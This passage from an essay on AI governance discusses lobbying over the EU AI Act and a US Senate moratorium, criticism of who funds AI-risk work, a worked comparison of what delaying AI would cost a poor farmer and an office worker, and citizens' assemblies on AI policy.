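The European Union's AI Act is a difficult case for Culpepper's theory. The political scientist Lundgren calls it the most far-reaching international initiative to regulate AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and AI was not the deciding issue in any European election in those years. Yet the law bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide sales.

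One reason is that the Commission's officials can work on a proposal for years without waiting for voters to demand it. Another is that groups other than business benefit from quiet politics. Culpepper cites research on Danish trade unions, which also get results through private negotiations. Consumer groups, academics and safety organisations can do the same if they have the staff to read drafts and attend meetings.

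Companies lobbied intensely over the EU's AI Act and influenced the outcome. The agreement reached in December 2023 had weaker rules for general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, than earlier drafts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses. The EU passed a strong law without much public pressure, but the lack of pressure may have made the law easier to weaken.

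The AI industry did worse in the US Senate in the summer of 2025. Much of it supported a plan by several senators to bar states for years from enforcing their own AI laws. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how Senator Marsha Blackburn announced a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz and abandoned it less than 24 hours later. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan. Child-safety groups, state officials and musicians had opposed it, many for reasons unrelated to catastrophic AI risk. The dispute changed so quickly that few voters can have followed it.

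### Whose agenda?

If small groups make the decisions, it matters who belongs to them. Critics say that catastrophic AI risk is the concern of a narrow and wealthy circle, and there is some evidence for this.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long been the largest charitable funder of work on AI risk. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2026 Transformer reported that large sums from Anthropic's employees could soon go to nonprofits that share the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members work on catastrophic AI risk. In surveys of the movement, about three quarters of respondents have been white, about two thirds have been men, and most have lived in rich countries. The surveys include people who work on malaria or animal welfare,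 so they are only a rough guide to who works on AI risk.

The rest of the AI field isn't much more diverse. In *A Roadmap for Action*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, complains that expertise in AI circulates largely in "elite and urban corridors". The institute (2025) also objects to how companies talk about artificial general intelligence, which it calls "the argument to end all other arguments". A goal or danger so vast and vague can make every other use of money look unimportant.

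Several prominent critics come from Africa, Asia and Latin America. The Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane wrote in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that technology built on Western values is "imported with little regulation or critical scrutiny". In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the Ethiopian-born computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticised the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, which they described as "an imagined system with more intelligence than anything we have ever seen". They traced both the hopes and the fears about it to a group of ideologies popular among rich technologists. The Mexican scholar Paola Ricaurte argued in *Ethics for the Majority World* (2022) that AI already does violence on a large scale, for example by extracting people's data and automating decisions about them.

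The Indian-born anthropologist Payal Arora makes almost the opposite complaint in *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024). She thinks Western experts are too gloomy about technology, and that young people in poorer countries are hopeful because they have more to gain from it. Birhane, by contrast, would presumably want African governments to examine imported AI more strictly. People in the Global South don't share a single view, and university researchers can't speak for farmers or street traders any more than engineers in San Francisco can.

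Some African researchers also work on catastrophic AI risk, and the ILINA Program in Nairobi trains people to do so. Its founder, Cecil Abungu, and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper that India, Singapore and other countries outside the usual group could considerably influence how the world governs this risk. They complained that the field had mostly ignored such countries.

### Does it matter who is worried?

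The critics may be right about who funds the field and still be wrong about the danger. American insurers campaigned for airbags, which reduced what they paid in claims, and airbags do save lives. Similarly, whether people can control a very capable AI system depends on how the system works, not on who paid for the research.

But funders influence which dangers researchers study. When a danger frightens a billionaire, there can soon be institutes devoted to it, while one that mainly affects data workers in Nairobi may get little attention until a journalist reports on it. So the critics have a good argument about how people divide money and attention, even if it isn't an argument against the risk itself.

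The campaign spending doesn't fit well with the critics' suspicion that talk of catastrophe serves AI companies, because Leading the Future's donors paid to defeat candidates who wanted stricter rules. It fits better with the narrower suspicion that Anthropic, which has money and a large safety staff, could gain from rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

People who give AI a low priority may still agree with those who give it a high one. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries, 70% of respondents thought AI needed regulation. Similarly, hardly anyone names nuclear power stations as their country's most important problem, but that doesn't mean people would accept an unsafe one nearby.

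Poor people could also have the least protection if something went wrong. At the start of 2022, about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with about three quarters of people in high-income countries. Richer countries would probably put their own people first again after a biological attack planned with AI or a collapse of the banking system. This argument doesn't apply to human extinction, since rich and poor would all die.

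### The price of delay

People with urgent needs could accept all of this and still object to slowing AI down. In sub-Saharan Africa, about one child in 15 dies before the age of five, compared with about one in 200 in rich countries. If AI could help prevent some of those deaths, more children would die with every year of delay, most of them in poor countries.

The table compares two imaginary people who care only about their own survival. The assumptions are that useful AI would reduce each person's yearly risk of death and that slowing AI development would delay that reduction by one year.

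| | Farmer far from a clinic | Office worker with good health care |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death now | 1% | 0.2% |
| Share of that risk AI would remove | 20% | 5% |
| Added risk from a year's delay | 0.2 points | 0.01 points |

The farmer should accept the delay only if it reduces her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points, while a reduction of 0.01 points is enough for the office worker. If both believe that a year's delay would reduce the danger by 0.1 points, the office worker should support it and the farmer should oppose it, and neither has misunderstood anything or been short-sighted.

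The result depends on which AI the delay affects. A health worker with a phone can already use AI to help read an X-ray, and a limit on training much more capable systems wouldn't take that away. The farmer may lack a clinic, a phone signal or medicine, which better AI won't provide by itself. But a more capable system might discover a better malaria vaccine, and then the delay would do harm. The comparison also changes if she counts her children's lives as well as her own, since both the benefits and the danger would be larger.

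Experts can estimate some of these numbers, but they can't decide for the farmer how much risk she should accept.

### Asking people who have no time

One way to find out what busy people would think about AI is to pay them to spend time on it. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lottery, adjust the selection to resemble the population, and usually pay them. The members question experts, discuss what they have heard and write recommendations. The political scientist James Fishkin developed another method, the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people answer a survey, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and then retake the survey.

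Paying 100 people $25 an hour to spend 30 hours each on an assembly would cost $75,000, about a thousandth of what AI super PACs spent on the midterms. Travel, child care, interpreters and staff would cost much more than the pay.

Several organisations have tried such methods on AI.

| Exercise | Participants | Where they lived | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' juries, 2019 | 36 | England | Explaining automated decisions |
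| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 | United Kingdom | Events around the Bletchley Park summit |
| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should behave |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 | Belgium | AI policy in the European Union |
| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | About 1,000 per round | More than 60 countries | Hopes, fears and rules for AI |

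Participants often reached more specific views than polls record. The English juries considered whether a computer should have to explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. Jurors tended to prefer accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, but put more weight on explanations in hiring and criminal justice. In Meta's forum, which Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped to run, most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans as long as users know what they are talking to. The forum also left people somewhat more positive about AI, whereas the talk at Harvard made newcomers more worried. What people hear evidently affects their views, so whoever chooses the experts has a great deal of influence. Meta paid for its own forum and was free to ignore the results.

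These exercises have included people on low incomes in rich countries, but online ones can't reach the two billion people without internet access. Some have also left out the people who know least about AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, the nonprofit behind the Global Dialogues, asked about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. They matched the sample to the population on age, sex, income and region, but selected only people who had some familiarity with generative AI. That probably produced more useful rules, but it also excluded many of the people who leave the subject to others.

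Small panels can also miss poor people by chance. If a tenth of the population is very poor, a random panel of 11 has a 31% chance of including none of them (0.9¹¹). With 100 members, the chance is almost zero.

The Global Assembly of 2021, which discussed climate change, is a better model for reaching poor people. Its organisers chose 100 locations through a lottery that favoured densely populated areas, and local groups recruited people in each one. About 70 of the 100 members lived on $10 a day or less. The local groups helped members get online, and interpreters translated the discussions. Deliberative polls in rural Uganda in 2014 had already found that people with little schooling could weigh difficult policy choices, using videos instead of written briefings.

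An assembly on catastrophic AI risk could recruit people in the same way and ask them about the choice the farmer and the office worker face. Members would need to hear from researchers who expect disaster, researchers who don't, and health workers who want better AI soon. The organisers should also survey a similar group who did not attend, because opinions about AI may change during those weeks even without the assembly.

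Politicians can ignore even a good citizens' assembly if they expect no one to notice its report. Ireland avoided this by following its assembly with a referendum. In 2017 the assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed the next year.
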